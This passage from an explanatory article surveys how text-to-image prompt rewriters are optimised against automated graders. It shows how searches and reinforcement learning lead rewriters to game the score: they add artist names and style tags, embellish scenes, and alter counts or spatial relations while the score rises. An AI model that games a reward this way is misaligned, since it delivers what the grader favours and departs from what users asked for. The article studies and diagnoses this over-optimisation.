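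The hints therefore seem to describe the grader in use rather than give general advice on good prompts. Another possible explanation is that a borrowed hint comes from a different run and may refer to wording the current rewriter has never tried. Borrowing hints from a second run against the same grader would separate the two explanations.

The choice of examples for the hint writer also affected the Promptist reward, which was 0.683 with 20 random prompts and 0.614 with the 20 best. Low-scoring prompts are useful because they give the hint writer something to compare the good ones with. Four random prompts did almost as well as 20, at 0.674, but giving the hint writer the entire history lowered the reward to 0.557, slightly below the score with no hints.

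### How a correlation becomes a habit

For several runs, Kim and colleagues show one hint, two of the 20 prompts the hint was based on, and two of the rewrites that followed. In one of these runs, the user's prompt was "a phoenix" and the grader was the LLM Grader, the multimodal model with a five-part rubric. The original prompt already scored 91.33 out of 100.

The two example prompts from the hint writer's input both asked for a digital painting with detailed plumage and mentioned Artgerm, an illustrator whose name is a common style tag. One added swirling flames and scored 93.67. The other had the bird rising from ashes under dramatic lighting and scored 93.13.

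The hint writer concluded from these and 18 other prompts that references to "Artgerm & Rutkowski are consistently helpful". It also recommended intricate feathers, evocative descriptions of fire and light, dramatic lighting and epic scale.

One of the two rewrites shown named Rutkowski and asked for "highly detailed fantasy art". It scored 94.33, while the other, which named no artist, scored 94.00. Each score is an average over three pictures, so one extra point on one picture would produce this difference, and the pair gives almost no support to the claim about artists.

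The prompts also differ in several ways at once, so the scores cannot separate the effect of the artist's name from that of the flames, the lighting or the plumage. A proper test would remove only the name from one prompt and draw both versions with the same noise. The loop does not include this test, and recommends the name simply because prompts containing it scored well.

The averages are also noisy. If the scores of single pictures from one prompt typically vary by 3 points, an average over three pictures will typically be off by about 1.7 points, while the four phoenix prompts above differ by at most 1.2 points. RATTPO uses the same noise samples in every round, which makes comparisons fairer but can also lead the search to favour wording that happens to suit those samples.

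A useless style tag can look helpful if most prompts contain it. Suppose 16 of the 20 prompts name an artist and the names have no effect on the score. About eight of the ten highest-scoring prompts will then name an artist, and so will about eight of the ten lowest-scoring prompts. A hint writer that looks mainly at the top of the list will recommend naming an artist because most of the prompts there do.

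Once the tag is in the hint, the next eight rewrites are more likely to contain it. Some of them will probably enter the list of best prompts, if only because most candidates now have the tag. The rewriter then receives the tag again in the prompts it is given to imitate, as Yang and colleagues described for text instructions. Later hint writers receive fewer prompts without the tag, so they are less likely to discover that it does nothing. The published excerpts cover only one step of each run, so this last part is an inference from how the loop works.

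In another run, for "a character wearing a white costume" with ImageReward as the grader, the hint made a recommendation with little visible support. One of the two example prompts asked for the style of WLOP, another popular digital artist, and scored 0.110. The other named no artist and scored 0.744. The hint nevertheless recommended references to WLOP, Rutkowski and Artgerm. Both rewrites shown named Rutkowski and Artgerm, and they scored 0.869 and 0.720. Among the other 18 prompts, those that named artists may have scored higher, but the language model may also have recommended artists because people who write about image prompts so often do.

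An experiment on text tasks makes that second possibility more plausible. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Good Prompt Optimizers?*, asked GPT-4 to study a model's mistakes and improve its instructions. In one condition they replaced the real mistakes with fake ones, made by flipping the model's answers. On three of four tasks the final results were about as good as with real mistakes, and the written feedback was similar whatever the errors were. The researchers concluded that GPT-4 relied more on its prior beliefs about the task than on the evidence.

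However, hints based on the right grader's scores did better than hints swapped in from another grader, which suggests that the scores matter. A hint could reflect both the scores and the language model's existing beliefs, with the scores determining which of those beliefs the model writes down.

The score can also rise when the reason behind a piece of advice is wrong. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) gives an example with puzzles about who is telling the truth. A language model acting as critic wrongly marked the answer "unknown" as a mistake, and the optimised prompt ended up effectively forbidding it. Accuracy improved because the model was usually wrong when it answered "unknown", even though that is the correct answer to some puzzles. A loop for images could similarly keep a false rule about artists because some other change in the same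 rewrites raised the score.

### The same rewriter with a different grader

With DSG as the grader, the same language model and the same instructions led to the opposite advice. The user's prompt, "two baseballs to the left of three tennis balls", scored 0.400. One rewrite, "Two baseballs, three tennis balls – arranged left to right", scored 0.667. Another described a close-up with high detail and realistic materials, and scored 0.333.

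The hint writer recommended a concise prompt focused on quantity and arrangement, and told the rewriter to "avoid overly descriptive or artistic terms". Of the next rewrites, "Two baseballs positioned left, followed by three tennis balls" scored 0.867 and "Baseball x2, tennis balls x3, left to right" scored 0.667.

The rewriter's instructions still called for better visual quality in this run, but the scores had more influence. This suggests that the direction of drift depends mainly on the grader, not on a fixed preference in the language model. The comparison with the phoenix is not controlled, because the user's prompt and the image model also differed, but the other runs that Kim and colleagues show mostly fit this pattern.

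| Original prompt | Grader | Score of the original | Advice in the hint | Scores of two later rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a phoenix | LLM Grader | 91.33 | Artist names, intricate plumage, dramatic light | 94.33, 94.00 |
| a character wearing a white costume | ImageReward | −0.861 | Ice, feathers and silk, strong light, artist names | 0.869, 0.720 |
| two baseballs to the left of three tennis balls | DSG | 0.400 | Short wording, no artistic terms | 0.867, 0.667 |
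| a butterfly on the right of a balloon | Object detector | 0.000 | Simple wording, no artistic jargon | 0.331, 0.329 |
| three bicycles, two frogs, two keys, two helmets and two pigs | Object detector | 0.167 | Quantities before detail or style | 0.300, 0.267 |
| a couch on the left of a dog | Object detector | 0.197 | Detailed room, couch and dog; realism; clear positions | 0.303, 0.229 |
| a wallet in front of a person | Object detector | 0.060 | Warm, candid portrait; photorealism; wallet in the foreground | 0.204, 0.102 |

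The last two rows are exceptions. An object detector doesn't directly reward warmth or realism, yet the hints recommended both. As with the "cinematic portrait" of the three cats, the phrases may have helped indirectly or may have appeared in the better prompts by chance. Chance is a plausible explanation for the wallet because all its scores were low and close together. A grader that checks only content therefore makes style tags less likely but does not rule them out.

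The language model also tends to add stylistic wording before it has received any scores. When Kim and colleagues asked for paraphrases with no history and no hint, it rewrote "Duck and dog crossbreed" as a request for a "highly detailed digital painting" with dramatic lighting and the tag "artstation". The instruction to improve visual quality probably encouraged this. A grader that rewards attractive images reinforces such additions from the first round, while scoring with DSG tends to remove the ones that make objects or positions harder to draw correctly.

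### RATTPO in 2026: four competing hypotheses

The November 2026 version changes the hint writer, which now receives the 16 best and 16 worst prompts and infers four competing hypotheses about what raises the score. In the ablation, four hypotheses gave better results than one.

Comparing the best prompts with the worst addresses the problem in the artist example. If a tag is as common among the worst prompts as among the best, the hint writer can tell that it makes little difference. But this works only while the history contains prompts without the tag. The two groups also overlap until the fourth round, because the first three rounds produce only 24 prompts. After that, the comparison leaves out a growing number of middling prompts. Extreme scores make a contrast easier to find, but they are also the most affected by luck.

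Having several hypotheses makes it less likely that one early guess will determine the rest of the run. In the phoenix run, the single hint combined artist names, detailed feathers, evocative fire and epic scale, and any of these could have caused a high score. Competing hypotheses might separate them, with one about detail and another about lighting. If different rewrites then follow different hypotheses, the next scores give some evidence of which is right, though this is not a controlled test because a rewriter usually changes other words too.

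Drawing ten pictures per prompt instead of three also makes the scores more reliable. If scores for single pictures vary by 3 points, the typical error of the average falls from about 1.7 points to 0.9.

The instructions for the hints changed too. In 2025 they set no limits on content, so the hint writer could name artists, materials and exact phrases. The 2026 instructions forbid prescribing particular details or wording. The hint writer could still note, for example, that the grader seems to give richly rendered surfaces higher scores, but should not recommend Artgerm or feathers of molten gold.

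This rule may make it harder for a chance correlation to lead directly to a fixed phrase in later prompts. If the rewriter has to work out how to apply a general idea, its rewrites may vary more, and a useless tag is less likely to appear in all of them. The rule might also help the user, since a general idea is easier to adapt to the request than a ready-made list of things to include.

Keeping hints general does not stop the rewriter from adding things. A hint to make the atmosphere richer contains no specific detail, but the rewriter has to invent some to follow it. The rewriter can also copy a tag from a high-scoring example without any hint. And if the grader does reward embellishment, an accurate general hint will lead to more of it.

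It is unclear how much the rule alone reduces drift. Comparing the two versions does not isolate its effect, because the number of hints, the choice of examples and the number of pictures per prompt also changed. A direct test would be to run the 2026 version with and without the rule on the same prompts and noise samples, then compare the number of unrequested details in the winning prompts.

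## Training a prompt rewriter on a fixed score

A prompt rewriter can be trained in advance with reinforcement learning, which avoids a new search for every prompt. During training, the rewriter rewords a practice prompt, the image model generates an image from it, and the grader scores the image. The training program then adjusts the rewriter's weights to make high-scoring wording more likely. After many thousands of practice prompts, the rewriter's patterns of wording are fixed, including any that exploit the grader.

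### Promptist: imitation, then reward

Hao and colleagues trained Promptist in two stages, and many later rewriters follow the same plan. The first stage was imitation. They made plainer versions of each human-written prompt, such as "dieselpunk blue wolf with fuzzy tail, concept art, dramatic, fantasy, pixiv". One version kept only the wolf and its tail, another also kept a single tag, and a language model produced the others by rephrasing. GPT-2 then learned to produce the full prompt from each plainer version, which in effect taught it to repeat a description and add tags.

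The second stage is reinforcement learning with this reward:

reward = aesthetic gain + relevance − KL penalty

- The aesthetic gain is the aesthetic predictor's score for pictures from the rewrite, minus its score for pictures from the original prompt.
- Relevance is min(20 × CLIP − 5.6, 0), where CLIP is the cosine similarity between the new pictures and the original prompt.
- The KL penalty grows as the rewriter moves away from its state after the imitation stage.

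The table shows average results on DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts from real users.

| Prompt | Aesthetic score | CLIP similarity |
|---|---|---|
| User's main content, without tags | 5.47 | 0.28 |
| Human-written prompt with tags | 5.87 | 0.26 |
| Rewrite after imitation only | 6.15 | 0.25 |
| Rewrite after reinforcement learning | 6.26 | 0.26 |

Imitation alone produced 0.68 of the 0.79-point gain in looks and all of the loss in similarity. Reinforcement learning then recovered a little of the similarity. The grader is therefore not the main source of Promptist's tags, at least on prompts of this kind. Reinforcement learning did more on everyday captions, which are less like the imitation data, raising the improvement in reward from 0.28 to 0.48.

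### What the relevance term leaves free

The relevance term can only subtract from the reward.

| CLIP similarity | 20 × CLIP − 5.6 | Relevance term |
|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.28 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.26 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| 0.24 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

A fall from 0.34 to 0.28 costs nothing. Below 0.28, each further loss of 0.01 costs as much as 0.2 points of aesthetic score.

Suppose the pictures from an original prompt have an aesthetic score of 5.5 and a similarity of 0.34. A careful rewrite that raises the aesthetic score to 5.6 and keeps the similarity at 0.34 earns a reward of 0.1. A rewrite with several style tags that reaches 6.2 while the similarity drops to 0.28 earns 0.7. With still more tags, the scores are 6.4 and 0.26, and the reward falls to 0.5, which is the aesthetic gain of 0.9 minus a similarity penalty of 0.4. The penalty discourages further loss of similarity,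 but it applies only below the threshold. Above the threshold, only a higher aesthetic score increases the reward, and adding style tags is an easy way to get one.

Not every prompt has this slack. The unmodified DiffusionDB prompts earned an average reward of about −0.3. They have no aesthetic gain, so all of it must be relevance penalty, and many of their pictures must score well below 0.28 even though the average is 0.28. For those prompts, a better match still raises the reward. Prompts that the image model already draws well have the most relevance to lose.

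Hao and colleagues set the cap from the usual range of CLIP scores, reasoning that once a picture is relevant enough, the rewriter should work on its looks. They report that pictures seemed relevant enough at a CLIP score of around 0.26. There is a case for the cap, since CLIP similarity is a coarse measure and an uncapped term would reward the stiff, literal wording that scores well on CLIP. But "relevant enough" is a judgement about typical prompts, and a user who asked for three cats may care about the difference that the cap leaves out of the score.

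The researchers saw drift during training. Very long rewrites sometimes gave "aesthetically pleasing but misleading results", especially for short inputs, so the researchers set a random length limit of 15 to 75 tokens (words or pieces of words) at each step. In a final check, three annotators generally preferred the pictures from rewritten prompts. They were judging which pictures were more pleasing, so their preference is weak evidence that the pictures matched what a user had asked for.

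### The KL penalty

Hao and colleagues added the KL penalty specifically to reduce over-optimisation. For each rewrite it equals

0.2 × ln( P(rewrite) / P₀(rewrite) )

where P is the probability that the rewriter in training gives to the rewrite, and P₀ is the probability that the imitation-stage rewriter gives to it. A rewrite that has become ten times as likely costs 0.2 × 2.3, or 0.46. The average of the logarithm over the rewriter's own output is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives the penalty its name.

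The penalty works well against strange wording. If a string of nonsense got a high score from the aesthetic predictor, the penalty would still be large, because the imitation-stage rewriter would almost never have produced that string. The penalty probably also preserves the subject of the user's prompt, because much of the imitation data repeats the user's words and a rewrite that dropped them would be unlikely under P₀.

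It does little against style tags, because the imitation-stage rewriter already uses them all the time. Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Sample Effective and Diverse Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation*, give the formula for the best possible rewriter under such a penalty:

P(rewrite) ∝ P₀(rewrite) × e^( reward / β )

Here β is the weight of the penalty, 0.2 in Promptist, and the reward excludes the penalty. Suppose that after the imitation stage, the rewriter adds tags 80% of the time and leaves the prompt plain 20% of the time. If both kinds of rewrite get the same reward, the best rewriter still adds tags 80% of the time. If the reward for tagged rewrites is 0.4 higher, their odds rise by a factor of e², about 7.4, and their share rises to 97%. The penalty favours tags in this example, because plain rewrites would need a reward 0.28 higher than tagged ones to reach even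 50%.

### Tags by rule

In *NeuroPrompts*, Rosenman, Lal and Howard (2023) used the same two stages with more data and a different grader. They tuned GPT-2 on 600,000 prompts from DiffusionDB, then rewarded it for raising PickScore, again with a KL weight of 0.2. Their rewriter only adds text after the user's prompt, so the original words stay in place. This prevents the wording from contradicting the user's prompt, although the added text can still cause the image to leave out a subject.

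The final step inserts tags by rule. Each rewrite must contain a keyword from each of six categories: style, artist, format, perspective, "booster" and "vibe". Unless the user chooses the keywords, the program draws five candidates per category at random. By default, every rewrite therefore names an artist, whether or not that suits the request.

The forced keywords added little even to the aesthetic score they were meant to raise. The average score was 5.64 for the plain prompts, 6.02 after imitation, 6.22 after reinforcement learning and 6.27 with the forced keywords. However, the interface lets users pick the keywords and ban phrases, which Promptist does not.

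### Collapse onto a few phrasings

Yun and colleagues noticed that Promptist tends to end very different prompts with similar strings of tags. To test how much the trained network contributed, they appended its most frequent endings directly to the user's text. They compared Promptist and this simpler method with their own rewriter, PAG (Prompt Adaptation with GFlowNets), on Promptist's reward without the KL penalty.

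| Source of the prompts | Promptist | Promptist's usual endings, attached by rule | PAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexica (human-written, with tags) | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.99 |
| DiffusionDB | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| COCO (everyday captions) | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Five-word descriptions by ChatGPT | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.88 |

On the two sets of plain descriptions, the fixed endings scored higher than Promptist, the network that had produced them. Hao and colleagues had earlier found the reverse when they added random groups of common tags to everyday captions. The best of their six groups scored −0.20, against 0.10 for Promptist. Yun and colleagues instead used the endings that Promptist added most often, so these contain most of what it had learned.

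Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this collapse because it maximises reward. If one ending scores slightly better than the others on average, training concentrates on it. PAG instead uses a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which learns to produce each rewrite about as often as the formula in the KL section gives, so two endings with nearly equal rewards both stay in use.

The change of method was not enough by itself. The first GFlowNet collapsed too, while a growing share of its neurons became inactive. Yun and colleagues added three remedies:

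- They reset the last layer of the network that estimates rewards every 2,000 steps.
- They kept showing the rewriter its best earlier rewrites.
- They gave it feedback at each word as well as at the end.

Replaying the best rewrites mattered most. Without it, the reward on everyday captions fell from 0.88 to 0.30.

The comparison somewhat favours PAG, because each figure in the table is the best of 16 rewrites per prompt, and 16 varied rewrites are more likely than 16 near-copies to include one that happens to score well. A user who receives a single rewrite does not get that benefit. The pictures became only slightly more varied. On everyday captions, the diversity of the wording rose from 0.07 to 0.32, while the diversity of the pictures, measured on a separate scale, rose from 0.19 to 0.21.

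More variety makes it less likely that one faulty phrase ends up in every prompt, but it does not correct the reward. If every high-scoring rewrite is embellished, PAG will produce more varied embellishments.

### POET: no imitation stage

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) dropped the imitation stage in *POET* because they argue that it is expensive and makes a rewriter explore less. Their main rewriter starts as an ordinary language model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.

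In each round of POET, the rewriter writes five versions of a prompt. A vision-language model compares the resulting pictures in pairs, and its votes determine the best and worst versions. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then makes the best version more likely and the worst less likely, with a KL-style restraint on how far the rewriter moves from a reference point. POET resets that reference point to the current rewriter at the start of every round, so the restraint limits each round's change but not the total change over six rounds.

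Chen and colleagues trained two rewriters. The general one was trained on votes on image quality and on two kinds of match to the prompt. The aesthetics one was trained on the same votes plus votes on visual appeal. GPT-4o, which was not used in training, then compared pictures made from the rewriters' versions of 500 test prompts with pictures from DALL-E 3. The figures are the share of comparisons won.

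| Image model | Match: original prompt | Match: general rewriter | Match: aesthetics rewriter | Appeal: original prompt | Appeal: general rewriter | Appeal: aesthetics rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-schnell | 0.419 | 0.561 | 0.424 | 0.314 | 0.476 | 0.818 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.360 | 0.575 | 0.391 | 0.350 | 0.491 | 0.800 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.425 | 0.542 | 0.401 | 0.230 | 0.456 | 0.799 |
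| JanusPro | 0.392 | 0.421 | 0.317 | 0.181 | 0.268 | 0.612 |

Adding one more reward removed most or all of the improvement in match. With Stable Diffusion 3.5 and JanusPro, the match was worse than with the unrewritten prompt. The drop for Stable Diffusion is small enough to be chance with 500 prompts, but the drop for JanusPro is harder to dismiss. In one published failure, the user asked for low light and the picture came out brighter. In another, the user asked for a fat man and the rewriter ignored this. Both are drift by contradiction, even though two of the other three rewards were meant to protect the match.

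The general rewriter's prompts still matched the original request, but they grew longer. To "An anime girl in a kimono", it added a serene atmosphere in round two, cherry blossoms in round four and a waterfall in round five. By round six, the prompt had lost the waterfall and described a beautiful girl posing elegantly in a Japanese garden. Without the imitation stage, the rewriter used descriptive prose instead of comma-separated tags, but it still added details. This was partly because the voting instructions told the judge not to count unrequested content as a mismatch unless it overwhelmed the main subject.

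Image quality and appeal, as judged by GPT-4o, declined after round six of training, while the match between image and prompt kept improving. Chen and colleagues suspect overfitting, because by then the rewriter had seen all 60,000 training prompts once. Over-optimising for the training judge would cause a similar decline in quality.

### Rewriters that grade themselves

A single vision-language model can both rewrite prompts and grade the resulting pictures. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to do this in *Self-Rewarding Large Vision-Language Models for Optimizing Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation*. The model wrote eight versions of each prompt, scored the pictures for aesthetics, likely human preference and relevance, and learned from the highest- and lowest-scoring versions. The researchers also trained it to judge its own evaluations, so the grader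 changed along with the rewriter.

| Stage | Aesthetic score | CLIP similarity | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 5.50 | 0.27 | 20.74 |
| After imitation | 5.95 | 0.25 | 20.79 |
| After round one | 6.31 | 0.24 | 20.81 |
| After round two | 6.59 | 0.24 | 20.86 |

The aesthetic score rose at every stage, while PickScore hardly moved and similarity fell. Self-grading is meant to improve the rewriter by improving the judge, but the judge's agreement with human choices rose only from 66.1% after imitation to 66.4% after round one. A version with a fixed judge reached an aesthetic score of only 6.26, so letting the judge change did raise the score, but it is less clear whether it made the pictures better for users.

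The wording also became narrower. "Fantasy" appeared 2,291 times in the rewrites of a test set of about 2,000 prompts, sometimes twice in the same sentence. Using the same model as rewriter and grader offers little protection against this, because a bias toward fantasy art in the rewriter is likely to be present in the grader too.

*PRISM* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) also uses one model for both rewriting and scoring, but takes the scores from a frozen copy. The reward gives a weight of 0.5 to how well the image matches the prompt, and 0.25 each to how good it looks and to human preference. An extra term penalises the largest weighted shortfall among the three. The reward has no threshold above which a closer match stops counting.

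In Tang and colleagues' tests with Stable Diffusion 3.5, reinforcement learning raised CLIP similarity from 0.280 to 0.291 and the aesthetic score from 6.20 to 6.31. The unrewritten prompts scored 0.282 and 6.11. The aesthetic gain is much smaller than Yang, Zhou and colleagues reported, but similarity did not fall. The newer image model may account for some of the difference. The older Promptist scored 0.283 for similarity on the same prompts, so even its tags did not measurably reduce similarity in these tests.

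### Sharing out the credit

Several prompt rewriters from 2026 use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several rewrites of one prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In *JustLLMGRPO* (2026), a system for generating chest X-rays, every word of a rewrite receives the same credit. With this method, if "three cats side by side, artstation" scores above average, training reinforces "artstation" as much as "side by side". As with hints, comparing high-scoring rewrites with low-scoring ones corrects this only while some rewrites lack "artstation".

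*SCOPE* (Jiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has the rewriter divide its prompt into units of meaning, such as an object or a count, and weights the training by unit. Its scores were on average 9.5% higher than plain GRPO's on GenEval and 7.6% higher on T2I-CompBench. Both tests check whether requested things are present, so they cannot show whether the method also reduces unrequested additions.

When rewards are combined, one can also dominate the others. If the images from different rewrites of a prompt get very different scores for looks but nearly the same scores for matching the prompt, the total mostly reflects looks. *APE* (2026) describes a variant of GRPO that puts each reward on a common scale before combining them, which should let a reward with small differences still affect the total.

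*Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) trains a prompt rewriter on corrected prompts instead of optimising it for a score. The system, FaithRewriter, first generates an image from an ordinary elaborate rewrite of the user's prompt. A multimodal model looks for a visible failure in the image and corrects the wording, and the system generates the image again. The two rewrites enter the training data as a pair only if the correction fixed the failure, preserved the request and caused no new error. A small text-only rewriter then learns to prefer the corrected version. Because both versions are long, it does not learn that longer is better, as it might if the comparison were with the user's short prompt.

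With an 8-billion-parameter rewriter, GPT-4o marked 74% of detailed questions about the pictures as satisfied, up from 60%. RePrompt, an existing trained rewriter, reached 69%. However, the questions cover the same six types of failure as the training data, and the GenEval score rose only from 0.87 to 0.89. The training also cannot discourage an unrequested detail that appears in both versions of a pair, because it can only teach a preference about what differs between them.

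### Training or searching

Whether training a rewriter saves computing time overall depends on how many prompts it will handle. A service with many users will quickly make up the time spent on training, but someone with 50 prompts will not. Promptist's 80 days on one graphics processor would be enough for about 11,500 ten-minute RATTPO searches, if the processors were equally fast. Yun and colleagues trained PAG in about 24 hours on four processors, or roughly 580 searches, but started from Promptist's published imitation-stage weights. POET's six rounds required 300,000 pictures, enough for as many as 625 searches with RATTPO's 2025 settings, plus about 3.6 million comparisons by the judge for the general rewriter.

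A search is easier to switch to a new grader than a trained rewriter, because its next run can use the new scores. The rewriter needs another round of reinforcement learning, and the result is uncertain. When Yun and colleagues retrained with Promptist's method, the score on ImageReward rose from 0.66 to 0.70, but the score on HPSv2 fell from 0.01 to −0.05, below the level after imitation alone. PAG scored 0.83 on ImageReward and 0.02 on HPSv2.

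Changing the image model is less of a problem. Chen and colleagues found that a rewriter trained with one image model usually helped another almost as much. But POET lowered JanusPro's GenEval score from 0.79 to 0.68.

The two approaches also tend to find different exploits. A search can settle on wording that raises the score for only one prompt. Training reinforces a habit only if it raises the average score over thousands of prompts, which removes much of the effect of luck and favours general exploits such as style tags. The rewriter then applies that habit to every user's prompts, even when the user wanted a plain photograph.

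If a trained rewriter adds the same wording to every prompt, an operator can easily find this before release by running it on a few hundred ordinary prompts and counting the words it adds. With a search, the operator has to check each one separately. The habit is harder to remove from a trained rewriter, because that takes new training or a filter on the output, whereas in a search the operator can change the instructions or the grader before the next run.

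## Recognising drift in the rewritten prompt

The quickest way to check a rewrite is to read it next to the original prompt. The 2025 version of Kim and colleagues' RATTPO paper, since retitled *Text-to-Image Prompt Optimization for Unseen Rewards*, includes many such pairs with their scores. The table gives real examples of the common signs of drift. The graders differ, so scores are comparable only within a row.

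| Sign | Rewriter | Original prompt | What the rewrite did | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked adjectives | RATTPO | "illustration of a colorful melting human head" | Asked for "bioluminescent, dripping hues", "organic textures", "intricate details" and "a mesmerizing ambiance" | −0.083 | 1.390 |
| Artist names and site tags | Promptist | "a hyperrealistic illustration of a monster covered in sand" | Added "by greg rutkowski and thomas kinkade, trendingrete artstation" | 90.00 | 90.00 |
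| Unrequested setting, lighting or mood | RATTPO | "a suitcase in front of a horse" | Added a "sunlit meadow" and "soft, cinematic lighting" | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| Changed relation | RATTPO | "a wallet in front of a person" | Became "Realistic photo of a person with a wallet visibly held" | 0.060 | 0.172 |
| Changed count | RATTPO | "three bicycles, two frogs, two keys, two helmets and two pigs" | Became "Three bicycles with two frogs, keys, helmets, and pigs" | 0.167 | 0.300 |
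| Subject gone | PAG | A scene with astronauts and a minion | Kept only style tags | −0.43 | −3.40 |

Some adjectives describe something an image model can draw, as "bioluminescent" describes a glow. "Mesmerizing" describes a viewer's reaction, so it can affect the picture only through training images paired with that word. The number of adjectives doesn't predict the score well. Another rewrite from the same step used almost as many and scored 0.903. A large number of adjectives can also make a more important change easy to miss. Here, the rewrite changed the user's "illustration" to a "digital painting".

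In the monster example, "trendingrete artstation" is presumably a garbled form of "trending on artstation". The LLM Grader score stayed at exactly 90.00, so the tag and the two painters' names did not raise it. Tags can also lower the score. Another user asked for a creature with a grizzly bear's body and an owl's head. Adding "elegant, intricate, fantasy" to the end of the unchanged sentence lowered the score from 70 to 48, although some of that drop could be chance.

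Those three words came from a simple rule-based method that Kim and colleagues included for comparison. The method uses a list of 15 tags common in human-made prompts. Promptist learned its tags from the same kind of source, so an artist's name in a rewrite may reflect the habits of people who used older image models, and does not show that the current model responds to it.

The suitcase prompt doesn't rule out a meadow. The grader was an object detector that checks which object is nearer. As with the "cinematic portrait" of the three cats, we can't tell from the score whether the additions helped raise it.

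In the last two RATTPO examples, the rewritten prompt drifts by contradiction and scores higher. Someone holding a wallet usually has it in front of them, so the detector can count this as a success, but a user who pictured a wallet lying on the pavement gets a different scene. In the list of objects, "two" now clearly applies only to the frogs. With five kinds of object, the counting rule checks ten items, so a score of 0.300 means the pictures matched three of them on average. The image model was already failing at most of the request, so dropping some of the numbers lost few points.

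Someone who reads only the prompt can also miss failures in the picture. One rewrite by OPT2I clearly describes a punk-rock frog on a boulder with a microphone and a studded leather jacket, yet it scored only 0.33 on DSG.

### When a bad rewrite also scores badly

The minion example is the most extreme of these failures. PAG, the rewriter that Yun and colleagues trained to produce varied high-reward prompts, dropped the astronauts and the minion and returned only style tags. A user would reject the result, and the grader's score also fell by almost three points.

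A relevance term can produce a fall of this size. Under Promptist's formula, pictures with a CLIP similarity of 0.10 to the original prompt lose 3.6 points for relevance, more than four times the average gain in looks that Promptist achieved on real users' prompts.

The score fell too, so this is not over-optimisation. The rewriter failed at its task, perhaps because it had learned how prompts usually end better than how to repeat their beginnings. Bad wording therefore does not prove over-optimisation. The sand monster is not a clear case either, since its tags left the score unchanged.

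A search that scores the original prompt and keeps the best candidate would discard the minion rewrite, which scored −3.40 against the original's −0.43. A trained rewriter that doesn't check the score would return it to the user. Comparing the two scores first would catch this failure, but not the changed wallet or the missing numbers, because those rewrites scored better than the originals.

### Telling useful detail from drift

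Most additions are less clear-cut than a missing subject. Three questions help to judge a phrase that the rewriter added:

1. Did the request leave this open?
2. Would the user accept the opposite choice?
3. Does the score fall without the phrase?

An added phrase that contradicts the request should be removed, whatever the score. If the request left the detail open, the test is whether the user would object to the opposite. In the 2026 version of RATTPO, the rewriter changed a request for a raccoon with a cane and a garbage bag to include "a narrow cane in one paw and a separate large black garbage bag". Hardly anyone would accept a bag that merges with the cane, so "separate" spells out something the user already meant. A white bag would probably do as well as a black one, so "black" is the rewriter's own choice.

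Mood is harder to judge. One user asked for a painting of hungry, homeless alien snails having dinner in a garbage dump. A rewrite that called it "a melancholic dinner" raised the LLM Grader score from 53.00 to 86.73. Melancholy suits the scene if the user meant it to be sad, but a user who meant it as a joke would prefer the opposite. If the intent is unclear, the operator has to ask.

The third question needs a deletion test, which involves removing one phrase, generating pictures from both prompts with the same noise samples, and comparing the average scores. The phrase can go if the score does not fall without it. A lower score means the phrase helps with something the grader measures, which may or may not matter to the user. For example, an aesthetic predictor will probably give a lower score without "cinematic lighting" even if the user wants a plain snapshot.

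The next table applies the questions to the suitcase rewrite. The phrases and the full prompt's score of 0.66 are real, but the user and the scores after each change are invented. The user wants a drawing for a children's travel story but hasn't said so.

| Phrase | Left open by the request? | Opposite acceptable? | Score after the change | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "majestic" | Yes | Yes, any horse will do | 0.65 | Delete |
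| "dappled gray or chestnut" | Yes | Yes, any colour will do | 0.68 | Delete |
| "pauses before" | No, it replaced "in front of" | No | 0.61 with the user's wording | Restore "in front of" |
| "vintage" | Yes | Yes, a new suitcase will do | 0.63 | Delete |
| "in a sunlit meadow" | Yes | Yes, a railway platform will do | 0.41 | Keep |
| "photorealistic detail" | Yes | Yes, and the user would prefer it | 0.52 | Delete despite the lower score |
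| "soft, cinematic lighting" | Yes | Yes, any lighting will do | 0.67 | Delete |

The user put the suitcase in front of the horse. In the rewrite, the horse "pauses before" the suitcase, which reverses their roles. Both wordings can describe the same scene, but the second can also mean that the horse is nearer to the viewer. Because the phrase specifies the relative position of the horse and suitcase, the test replaces it with the user's words instead of deleting it.

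This user can accept the added meadow, which helps the detector confirm something they asked for. "Photorealistic detail" also helps the detector but makes the picture less like what they want. Someone using only the deletion test would have kept both additions.

The new prompt, "a suitcase in front of a horse in a sunlit meadow", needs its own score because phrases can have overlapping effects. For example, "photorealistic detail" and "soft, cinematic lighting" might both lead to a photographic look, so removing either one changes little but removing both changes a lot.

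Testing seven changes with ten pictures each takes 70 pictures, plus ten for the full prompt if the operator hasn't kept them, whereas a full search with RATTPO's 2026 settings takes 1,600. But ten pictures per prompt give only a rough answer. If single pictures from one prompt typically vary by 0.2, the difference between two averages is typically off by about 0.09. Using the same noise samples for both prompts usually reduces this error. In the illustration, only the meadow and the photorealism made a difference larger than 0.09.

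### Losing the user's intent without a score

A rewriter can add unwanted details even when nothing rewards it for doing so. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) tested this with OpenAI's image models in December 2023, in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*. They showed each participant one of 15 target images and gave them at least ten attempts to reproduce it by writing prompts. The best-performing 20% earned a bonus. The final analysis covers 1,893 people.

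The researchers assigned participants at random to one of three systems:

- DALL-E 2, an older model that received the prompt as written.
- DALL-E 3, with a hidden instruction telling GPT-4 to leave the prompt unchanged.
- DALL-E 3 with its default behaviour, in which GPT-4 rewrote each prompt before the image model received it.

Participants did not know that GPT-4 might change their words. The researchers generated ten images from each prompt and measured their average CLIP similarity to the target image.

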